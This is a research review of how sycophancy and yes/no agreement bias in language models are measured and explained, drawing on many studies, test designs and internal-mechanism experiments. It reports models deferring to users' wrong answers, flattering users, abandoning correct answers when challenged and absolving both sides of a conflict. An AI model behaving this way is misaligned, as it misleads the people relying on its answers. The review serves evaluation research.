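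Many tests of sycophancy contain only one of these six cells. Let s be the share of statements the model would accept without any bias, a its bias toward agreeing with any statement, and u its bias toward the user's view. If these are additive, the model agrees with users' opinions at a rate of s + a + u. A rate of 80% could mean that the model shares most of the opinions, that it agrees with nearly everything, or that it defers to users.

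Adding reversed statements removes s, because the average of s + a + u and 1 − s + a + u is ½ + a + u, but a and u remain combined. Separating them requires either a version without a user's view or one with a user who rejects the statement. When the user rejects the statement, the model agrees with the statement at a rate of s + a − u, so u is half the difference between the agreement rates for the two users.

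### The original tests

Perez and colleagues (2022) created an early and much-copied test in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. As Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, a user gives some personal background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question about politics, philosophy or language-processing research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view. When Yang, Zehr and colleagues ran the test themselves, three open base models scored 71–72%, and the finished versions scored 92–94%.

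If users hold each position equally often, and each position appears as option A equally often, a model with fixed opinions scores 50%. So does a model that always picks "A" or always picks "agree". Agreement bias therefore can't raise the score when this test is fully balanced.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, define sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They tested five chat assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, mostly by comparing the answers each gave when the user expressed a view with those it gave when the user expressed none.

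- In the feedback test, the user asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, and in some versions claimed to like or dislike it.
- In the answer test, the user suggested an answer to a factual question while admitting to being unsure. Suggesting a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%.
- In the challenge test, the user replied to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.
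- In the mimicry test, the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

The feedback test best separates agreement with statements from agreement with users. Assistants gave more positive feedback when the user liked the text and more negative feedback when the user disliked it. A general tendency toward positive answers can't explain the more negative feedback.

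A one-sided test can also make a model look better than it is. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tests whether models reject wrong sums that a user endorses, but it includes no correct sums, so a model that rejects every sum would get a perfect score. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) avoids this by counting agreement with correct and incorrect claims separately, and only on questions that the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer.

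### The same claim from different people

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. When the prompt began with "I believe the right answer is" and a wrong letter, the models gave that answer 64% of the time on average. Deference explains only part of this rate, because a model guessing among four options would match the user 25% of the time. The models chose the wrong answer less often when the prompt attributed it to others ("They believe"), so part of the effect is specific to the user. When the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor, the rate changed by at most 4.4 percentage points.

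Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, added a control sentence that mentions an option without endorsing it, such as "One of the listed options is B". In 13 versions of models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, they measured how far each sentence moved the log-odds of the wrong answer relative to the right one. The mention alone had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement, and between a third and three quarters of the effect of a user insisting on the answer. Much of the apparent deference in such tests is therefore a response to seeing the letter.

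In the base models, the user's opinion added about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a mention, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the released versions of three model families, it added between two and four units. A professor's opinion added similar amounts. Some of this is reasonable for factual questions, since other people's answers are evidence. It is harder to defend when the user is no more likely to know the answer than anyone else.

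The same push changes more answers when the model is close to a tie, as with the wording biases in Huang's dilemmas. If a model favours the right answer by 5 to 1 (a lead of 1.6 units), a push of 2 units towards the wrong answer changes its answer. If it favours the right answer by 20 to 1 (a lead of 3 units), the same push does not. A low rate of changed answers can therefore be due to the model's confidence, even when the user influenced it.

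Even for opinions, which have no correct answer, a model's response can depend on the speaker. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models weigh the same moral view differently depending on who is said to hold it. Syco-Bench, a set of sycophancy tests described in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), includes a direct measure of how much a model favours the user's idea over another person's.

### Questions, statements and convictions

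A statement in a chat is always at least partly attributed to the user, who typed it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) compared questions such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" with the same claim worded as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."). They wrote 40 questions on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and ten other versions of each, including affirmed and negated claims and beliefs attributed to "the user" instead of "I". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short replies, and two language models graded the replies for agreement, flattery and similar behaviour.

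Replies to questions scored almost zero, and replies to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher. On the statistical model's scale, changing a question to a plain statement added 2.8 units, changing the statement to a belief added 0.9, and changing the belief to a conviction added only 0.1. Replies to prompts that used "I" scored 0.2 higher than replies to prompts that used "the user". Most of the increase therefore came from changing the question to a statement, without any words such as "I believe".

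Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference in sycophancy scores to the form of the user's input. The grading probably contributes too, because a neutral question contains no opinion for the reply to agree with excessively. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since the median score over all replies was 1 out of 15. The researchers also found that telling a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced the scores more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

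This suggests that a model might treat a bare questionnaire item as the user's opinion. An instruction to rate the statement makes that less likely but may not rule it out. Agreement bias measured in a chat model could therefore include some sycophancy toward a user who never expressed a view.

### "Right?" and "maybe?"

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested how 106 models respond to small changes in the way a user asks for agreement. Each of 20 questions offered a choice between two defensible options. Half were matters of taste, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow, and half were more serious, such as buying or renting a home. The models had to answer "yes" or "no", and every version of a question appeared once for each option, so a model's preference for Luna over Willow cancels out.

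Each choice came in three wordings. The main wording named only the option in question ("Is Luna the better choice?"), another listed both options first, and a third asked "Should I go with Luna?". For each wording, the user either asked a neutral question or made a statement ending in "right?" or "maybe?". The table shows the rate of "yes" answers, averaged across models.

| Wording | Neutral question | "..., right?" | "..., maybe?" | "Right?" minus neutral | "Maybe?" minus "right?" |
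|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One option named | 48% | 41% | 68% | −7 | +27 |
| Both options named | 31% | 29% | 59% | −1 | +30 |
| "Should I go with...?" | 71% | 54% | 75% | −17 | +21 |

Under the main wording, "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in 103 of the 106 models. Part of the gap may come from the meaning of the sentence, since a model can accept without contradiction both that Luna might be the better choice and that Willow might be. This reading is less natural under the third wording, where the gap was smaller but still 21 points.

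The effect of "right?" varied with the age of the model. In five of six model families, it changed from zero or positive in the oldest releases to negative in the newest. It went from +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The change was smaller in the other families, with the latest Grok model at −3, and DeepSeek's models didn't follow the pattern. Newer models are also usually more capable, so the comparison can't show whether age itself matters.

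The models that resisted "right?" were still influenced by the user. When Parikh had the user say "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of 106 models. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often than at baseline when the user added "right?", but 48 points more often when the user had settled on the option. Using "correct?" instead of "right?" gave nearly the same results, so the resistance extends beyond one word.

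Models might agree with a settled decision because contradicting it seems pointless. Parikh checked this on an earlier set of 45 models with "I'm leaning toward Luna", which leaves the decision open. Of the 17 models that resisted "right?", 15 agreed at least as often with this wording as with the neutral question. The models therefore seem to respond to the form of the request as well as to what it reveals about the user's preference. Training against sycophancy on similar prompts could have caused this, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

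Agreeing with a stated preference can be reasonable. If someone has settled on the name Luna for their cat, that is a decent reason to think it is the better name. But "right?" reveals much the same preference, so this reasoning doesn't explain why many models agreed less when the prompt included it.

### The habit of saying "yes" and the choice of baseline

Some of the older models' extra agreement came from the word "yes". When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, as Huang had done, the effect of "right?" fell from +32 to +4 points for MythoMax, from +24 to +6 for Phi-4 and from +16 to 0 for Qwen 2.5 72B. But of the 49 models that "right?" had clearly made less likely to agree, 48 still agreed less when the answers were letters.

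The neutral questions also provide a rough estimate of agreement bias. If exactly one option is better, a model without bias should answer "yes" half the time on average. Under the main wording, the average "yes" rate was 48%, but individual models ranged from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 91% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This interpretation is not Parikh's. As with Huang's dilemmas, "no" to both options can be a legitimate answer, and some models may answer "no" instead of declining to choose. Listing both options lowered the average to 31%, perhaps because it made a tie more obvious.

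How often a model says "yes" to neutral questions also affects the apparent size and direction of its sycophancy. When both options were named, Claude Haiku 4.5 said "yes" to 2% of the neutral questions, so "right?" could hardly lower its agreement. When the neutral question was "Should I go with...?", it said "yes" 59% of the time, compared with 8% for "right?". GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with 91% of neutral questions under the main wording, which left little room for an increase. When both options were named, it agreed with 56%, and "right?" raised that by 29 points.

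These limits can hide an effect but not reverse it. Parikh found another reason for the reversals. When a change of wording raised a model's neutral rate by 10 points, its agreement with "right?" rose by only about 6, so the measured effect of "right?" fell by about 4. The same models can therefore look mostly resistant under one wording and roughly balanced under another. Comparing "maybe?" with "right?" avoids this problem because neither is a neutral baseline.

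### What changes during training

Parikh repeated the main test on four open training pipelines, whose developers publish the model at more than one stage. The table gives the effects in percentage points for each pipeline's base model and final version.

| Pipeline | "Right?" minus neutral, base → final | Stated preference minus neutral, base → final | "Maybe?" minus "right?", base → final |
|---|---|---|---|
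| OLMo 3.1 32B | +9 → +16 | +19 → +36 | −3 → +13 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −1 → +9 | −1 → +18 | +5 → +10 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +3 → +4 | +2 → +24 | −4 → +22 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | −1 → +9 | +17 → +31 | 0 → +28 |

No version, including the intermediate ones, showed clear resistance to "right?". The preference for "maybe?" over "right?" appeared in all four final versions but in none of the base models, so later training seems to create it. Two of the base models already agreed more when the user stated a preference, and later training strengthened that tendency in every pipeline.

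Llama 3.1 8B, the Tülu base model, showed almost no effect of a stated preference, but Yao and colleagues found that it moved toward a user's suggested answer on factual questions. The difference could come from the task or the measure. The model also gave a clear "yes" or "no" only about half the time in Parikh's test.

These pipelines resemble the older models in the main sample. None of them produced resistance to "right?", so we can't use them to learn what made newer commercial models resist it.

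### Agreeing with both sides of a conflict

A model that defers to whoever is speaking should take both sides of the same argument. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested this with 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault. They wrote up each conflict from both parties' points of view and asked the model whether the narrator of each version was at fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash absolved both narrators in 82% of the conflicts through its API and 43% in the consumer app. But ChatGPT absolved both narrators more often in the app, by 24 percentage points.

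A model that absolves both people contradicts itself, but it isn't necessarily being sycophantic. A model that ignored the stories and said "not at fault" 91% of the time would absolve both narrators in about 83% of cases. Verdict attachment also showed that a model can agree both with approving of an action and with opposing it when no user has taken a side. Each narrator gives a partial account, so even a careful reader might find both convincing.

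A researcher could isolate the effect of the user by having an outsider tell both stories. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports a related comparison in which seven models judged posts independently and also replied to the people who wrote them. The models tended to soften or omit negative judgments in their replies, which suggests that addressing the writer itself affects how they respond.

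A language model can soften a judgment without changing it. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite human comments to acknowledge the other person's perspective. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, but scores for "social sycophancy", which covers validation and indirect criticism, rose substantially. A reply can therefore score high while telling the user that they were wrong. This makes such scores poor evidence about agreement bias, which concerns the answer rather than its tone.

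### Do the two tendencies have a common cause?

The usual argument for a common cause is that training rewards agreement. Developers often train chat models on people's choices between pairs of replies. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 such pairs and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though any single feature changed the probability by at most about 6%. Reward models, which score replies during training, can also favour agreement. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), five of them switched from a right answer to a user's wrong suggestion in 12–87% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. A model trained this way might learn to agree in general, including with questionnaire items.

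But preference training rewards agreeing with the user, which sometimes means rejecting a statement. The reward may also be too narrow to support this argument. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found only a small average preference for validating replies in three datasets, and the largest preferences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Yang and colleagues found that models were almost as sycophantic before preference training as after it.

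In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai gave 13 small models 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. They measured each persona's agreeableness with a balanced 40-item questionnaire, then presented the personas with 4,950 opinions followed by requests for agreement such as "Don't you agree?". In nine models, more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often. The correlation reached 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B but was −0.48 for GPT-OSS 20B.

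Because the questionnaire is balanced, agreement bias can't explain the agreeableness scores. It could still explain some of the agreement with users, since the test doesn't compare users' opinions with opposite or unattributed ones. Qwen3 0.6B agreed with every opinion under every persona, so it might defer completely to users, or it might agree with any statement. Braun also considers "Don't you agree?" unsuitable for measuring acquiescence, because it isn't always clear whether "yes" means agreement.

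A simpler explanation for the correlation is that the models played their characters well, since an agreeable character should agree more often than a confrontational one. Personas also made most of the models less sycophantic overall. Llama 3.1 8B's agreement score, for example, fell from 0.36 without a persona to an average of 0.05 with one. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models that naturally lean toward "agree" also defer more to users.

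Comparisons across models suggest that agreeing with statements and agreeing with users are mostly separate tendencies. On personality questionnaires, some models lean toward agreement and others toward disagreement, but all but one of Parikh's models agreed more often when the user stated a preference. Even a model that leans strongly toward "no" can move toward the user. Eleven of Parikh's models said "yes" to fewer than 10% of the neutral questions under the main wording, and at least ten of those eleven agreed more often once the user had stated a preference.

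Parikh also found that a model's neutral rate was nearly unrelated to its response to "right?", with correlations below 0.2 in absolute value. If a general tendency to agree caused both, models that often said "yes" to neutral questions should also have responded more favourably to "right?". This evidence is incomplete because "right?" is a poor measure of deference in models that resist it. The correlation between the neutral rate and the effect of a stated preference would be more informative.

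Sycophancy may also have more than one cause. Yao and colleagues found that base models already moved toward claims in a prompt, but mostly kept their answers when a user objected in conversation without suggesting another answer. The trained versions gave up correct answers much more readily. If deferring to a suggestion and giving in to an objection have different causes, a single tendency to agree is unlikely to explain both behaviors and questionnaire answers.

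Agreement with statements and agreement with users still overlap to some extent. A habit of saying "yes" inflated the response to "right?" in several older models, and it can also inflate agreement on yes-no questionnaires. Testing the models' internal mechanisms could show how much more the two biases share. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that a few attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text, carry the user's opinion toward the answer. Disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. Researchers could disable the same heads and give the model a balanced questionnaire that doesn't include a user's view. If the model's agreement bias stayed the same, those heads would not be a shared cause.

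## Where the bias comes from

Research on causes mostly uses yes-no questions with known answers, not personality statements, so it explains some of the earlier findings better than others.

### How often "yes" and "no" appear in text

A model might favour whichever word was more common in its training text. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested this partly to learn why children tend to say "yes" whatever the question. Children may do this either because of social pressure or because they hear the word so often. Language models learn from word patterns, so a consistent lean toward "yes" in models would support the word-frequency explanation.

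The study covered 16 open-weight models from four families, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned. One set of questions tested general knowledge ("Does an iguana bask in the sun?"). In the other set, each question followed a one-sentence story ("Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?"). "Yes" was the correct answer to half the questions in each set. The bias score was the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions.

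When the prompt contained only the question, all four model families leaned toward "yes" on general knowledge, but three leaned toward "no" on the stories. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reversed some of these leans. Word frequency in the training text is the same for every question and prompt, so it can't explain these reversals by itself.

Bhatt and Ivanova also measured how probable "yes" and "no" were at the start of a text, before any question, and subtracted that preference from the model's answers. If word frequency alone caused the bias, this should have removed it. In one of the four conditions, 44% of the average bias remained. In the other three, the bias reversed, and in one of those it was slightly larger than before.

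This rules out only the simplest version of the idea, because "yes" may be rare at the start of a document but common after certain kinds of question. A later paper, *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), includes a better test, which kept the instruction and worked examples but replaced the question with placeholders such as "N/A". For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, correcting for the resulting preference removed about 90% of the bias on arithmetic and story questions, 53% on general knowledge and 30% on reading comprehension. Much of the bias can therefore exist before the model receives a question, but it comes from the whole prompt and not only from the two answer words.

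The corrections were also hard to reuse. Across yes-no and other multiple-choice questions, a correction estimated for one model kept at least 80% of its benefit on a related model in only 10% of cases. The rate was also 10% when a correction was reused on a different prompt, and 22% on a different dataset.

### Size and instruction tuning

*RBCorr* covers 12 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. On 6,600 yes-no questions, with two worked examples in the prompt, the models generally leaned moderately toward "no". The second example always had the answer "yes", so the models weren't just copying the most recent answer. Larger and instruction-tuned models divided their answers more evenly.

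A model's answers can become more evenly split while its bias stays just as strong. When half the correct answers are "yes", a model that gets everything right will split its answers evenly whatever its bias. On such a test, it helps to check how many of the model's errors go in the same direction. If E is the share of answers that are wrong and B is the distance of the "yes" share from one half, then the more common error, whether a wrong "yes" or a wrong "no", makes up (E + B)/(2E) of all errors. The table applies this formula to the published figures for Llama 3.1 8B.

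| Questions | Errors, base | Errors, tuned | Errors in the same direction, base | Errors in the same direction, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 26% | 21% | 89% | 88% |
| Reading comprehension | 41% | 13% | 100% | 99% |
| General knowledge | 21% | 14% | 94% | 63% |
| One-sentence stories | 34% | 25% | 95% | 74% |

The tuned model made fewer errors on all four sets. On arithmetic and reading comprehension, its remaining errors were as one-sided as before, so tuning seems to have left the bias in place but reduced the number of questions where it determined the answer. On the other two sets, the bias seems to have weakened.

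The base model also had more of the necessary information than its answers suggested. After Bhatt and Ivanova corrected its bias, its accuracy on reading comprehension rose from 59% to 88%, about the same as the tuned model's 87%.

These results conflict with those of Cheung and colleagues on moral dilemmas, where the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 leaned toward "no" and the base model didn't. Tuning may reduce the lean on factual questions by teaching a model to answer more accurately, and create one on moral questions by teaching it to be careful about endorsing actions. In the open training pipelines described earlier, later training also made models agree more with a user's stated preference. "Instruction tuning" is therefore too broad to count as a single cause.

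### Missing knowledge

A model that doesn't know the answer may say "no" by default. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with four models and seven sets of questions. They sorted the questions by what each model knew, which they first checked without asking for a "yes" or "no".

For questions with short answers, they asked the model directly and allowed it to reply "Unanswerable". For yes-no questions, they asked it to choose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know". They repeated this with the options in three orders and kept only the questions that the model answered consistently. They took a correct answer to mean that the model knew the fact, a wrong answer to mean that it had a false belief, and "I don't know" or "Unanswerable" to mean that it lacked the knowledge.

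They then turned every question into a yes-no question. The table shows the lean toward "no", measured as accuracy when "no" is correct minus accuracy when "yes" is correct. The last three columns cover only questions where the knowledge was missing.

| Model | Known | False belief | Missing | "Unanswerable" allowed | Step-by-step reasoning | Source text supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
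| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.83 | −0.03 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.15 | −0.06 | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Every model leaned furthest toward "no" on questions it lacked the knowledge to answer. This pattern alone doesn't prove that missing knowledge was the cause, because those questions may also be more obscure or oddly worded. Supplying the source text is a better test because the question stays the same, and doing so greatly reduced the lean in the three models that had a substantial one. Size doesn't explain the differences between models, since GPT-4o leaned further toward "no" than the much smaller Mistral.

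"No" often seems to mean "I don't know". When "Unanswerable" was available, Qwen switched to it on 94% of the questions with missing knowledge that it had answered "no", but on only 30–46% of those it had answered "yes". But it also switched on 60% of the questions where it knew the answer and had correctly said "no".

The word "no" itself matters too. In another version, the options stated their content instead of saying "yes" and "no". When models lacked the relevant knowledge, they leaned more strongly toward the negative answer in the yes-no version in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. If they had been guessing sensibly that an unfamiliar claim is probably false, the lean should have been about the same in both versions.

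### Why studies disagree about reasoning

Song and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning amplifies the lean toward "no". In their table, however, the lean increased for GPT-4o and Mistral and decreased slightly for Llama and Qwen. They base their conclusion on a score equal to the lean in the yes-no version minus the lean in the version with content options. Qwen's score rose because reasoning cut its lean in the content version from 0.26 to −0.03, while its lean in the yes-no version fell only slightly.

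One example suggests how reasoning can lead to "no". GPT-4o had correctly said that the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto. When it reasoned first, it named the right author but said there was no widely available information about whether he had attended, and changed its answer to "no".

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect in the opposite direction in Qwen2.5 7B, one of the same models. On questions about cause and effect in invented worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer, reasoning raised the model's rate of "yes" answers from 11% to 79%. The results may differ partly because these prompts contained the evidence needed to answer, whereas reasoning can't supply a fact that the model lacks. Huang's moral dilemmas also included all the relevant information, and there reasoning reduced the largest biases. But missing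 information can't be the whole explanation, because when Song and colleagues supplied the source text for missing facts, reasoning changed the lean by only −0.05 to +0.07.

### Attention to the word "No"

In *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) looked for the bias inside four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts instructed the models to answer "Yes" or "No", and the researchers scored each attention head by how much more it attended to "No" than to "Yes" in those instructions. The total score correlated with the model's confidence in answering "no", with coefficients of 0.36 to 0.63. Mostly the same heads had high scores on different kinds of question.

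This correlation doesn't show that the heads cause the bias. A model might attend to the word "no" because it is already about to give that answer. Yu and colleagues therefore retrained the highest-scoring heads on questions where the model knew the answer but had wrongly said "no".

On questions asking whether a proposed answer to a maths problem was right, Llama 3 8B said "yes" to 34% of the right answers before retraining and 84% after. The published precision figures imply that it also said "yes" to about a quarter of the wrong answers before retraining and about three quarters after. Accuracy stayed near 54%, so on this task the retraining mostly replaced a lean toward "no" with one toward "yes".

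All the training examples had "yes" as the correct answer, so retraining any set of heads could have produced some of this shift. The choice of heads matters, because retraining random heads worked less well, but the original lean could still have begun elsewhere in the network.

A later result suggests how these heads might interact with missing knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, Song and colleagues found nearly the same attention score for known and missing facts (5.88 and 5.71), but the lean toward "no" rose from 0.10 for known facts to 0.64 for missing ones. A constant push toward "no" would explain both results if it determined the answer only when the model had little other information to use. It would also fit Huang's finding that wording has the largest effect when a model is nearly undecided.

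### A direction for agreement

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on pairs of opposite claims, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. The prompt asked the model to act as a friend and presented each claim as the user's opinion. On seven of the 25 topics, the model usually agreed with both claims, with an average agreement rate of 93%.

Buchan took the network's average internal activity before "no" answers and subtracted its average before "yes" answers. Adding this difference to the activity while the model generated new answers, a technique called steering, cut agreement on those seven topics by 89%. It also cut agreement with true claims, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, so the intervention affected agreement in general and not only deference to the user. The same method had little effect in Mistral 7B.

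In these prompts, agreeing always meant answering "yes", so the steering may have affected the model's use of that word rather than its tendency to agree. The controls from Huang's moral dilemmas would distinguish between the two.

The prompt also determined whether the model tended to agree or disagree. When Buchan removed the friend and the "I think" from the prompt, agreement on the seven topics fell from 93% to 5%. The model went from accepting both claims to rejecting both, though rejecting both is reasonable for someone with no preference between cats and dogs.

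Chen and colleagues found further evidence that deference has several parts. The attention heads that carry a user's opinion differ from those that make a model abandon its answer when the user only asks "Are you sure?".

### Other internal evidence

A model can represent the right answer internally and still give the wrong one. Ding and Zhang trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity that identified the correct answer to about 97% of the questions that contradicted common sense. The models' yes-no answers were right only 35–53% of the time. Qwen2.5 7B got 99% right when it chose between two labelled causal directions instead of answering yes or no.

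Replacing part of Qwen's internal state with the state from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. This shows that the internal state affects the answer, but not that it contains a general lean toward "yes" or "no". The classifier's accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the causal direction partly coincided with the format of the question.

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish prompts that encouraged a bias from prompts that warned against it, with 97.8% accuracy. The prompts used different words, so the classifiers may have detected only the wording. The steering experiments are more informative because they reduced biased answers by 26–32%. But the "response bias" they tested is a preference for the first option, not for agreement.

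Experiments on whether models can detect changes to their own internal activity provide some evidence about whether they default to "yes" or "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes internal features that promote "No" by default, and a trained adjustment that seems to counteract them partly through a general push toward "yes". However, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that inserting unrelated concepts didn't make models generally more likely to say "yes" to factual questions, although it did make them more likely to say "yes" to absurd questions close to the experiment's topic.

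### Which causes fit which findings

| Candidate cause | Pull it could explain | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of "yes" and "no" in text | Either way, but the same for every question | Answer words |
| Missing knowledge | Mostly toward "no" | Mostly answer words |
| Heads that attend to "No" | Toward "no" | Answer words |
| General agree-disagree direction | Either way | Agreement, or the words used to express it |
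| Willingness to claim human experiences | Either way | Responses to particular statements |
| Misreading reversed items | Either way, depending on the trait | Understanding of the statement |

The first three causes help explain answers to yes-no questions, but not the personality results of Meyer and colleagues, whose answer scales didn't contain "yes" or "no". Some models do misread negation, and *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that disabling certain attention modules largely restored correct handling of "not". But Meyer and colleagues got almost the same personality results without the negated items.

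Willingness to claim human experiences is a promising explanation for the personality results. A model trained to deny having feelings might reject both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", which would count as disagreement bias, while a model that readily speaks as a person might accept both. Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the main dimension in their questionnaire data partly as this willingness. But willingness to claim human experiences can't explain why some models gave the same answer to all 300 items, or why a preference for one option also appeared in choices between gambles.

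Meyer and colleagues doubt that post-training causes the bias, because sycophancy learned in post-training should push every model toward agreement, whereas some of the models they tested leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement. This is evidence against post-training having the same effect on every model, but developers could have trained their models differently, so that some learned to accept statements about themselves and others learned to deny them.

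One proposed explanation for the larger bias on risk tests than on personality tests is that the training text contains more about personality tests. That would resemble the effect of missing knowledge, where each model falls back on its own default when it has little information. Comparing base models with their tuned versions on a balanced questionnaire would show whether those defaults exist before tuning.
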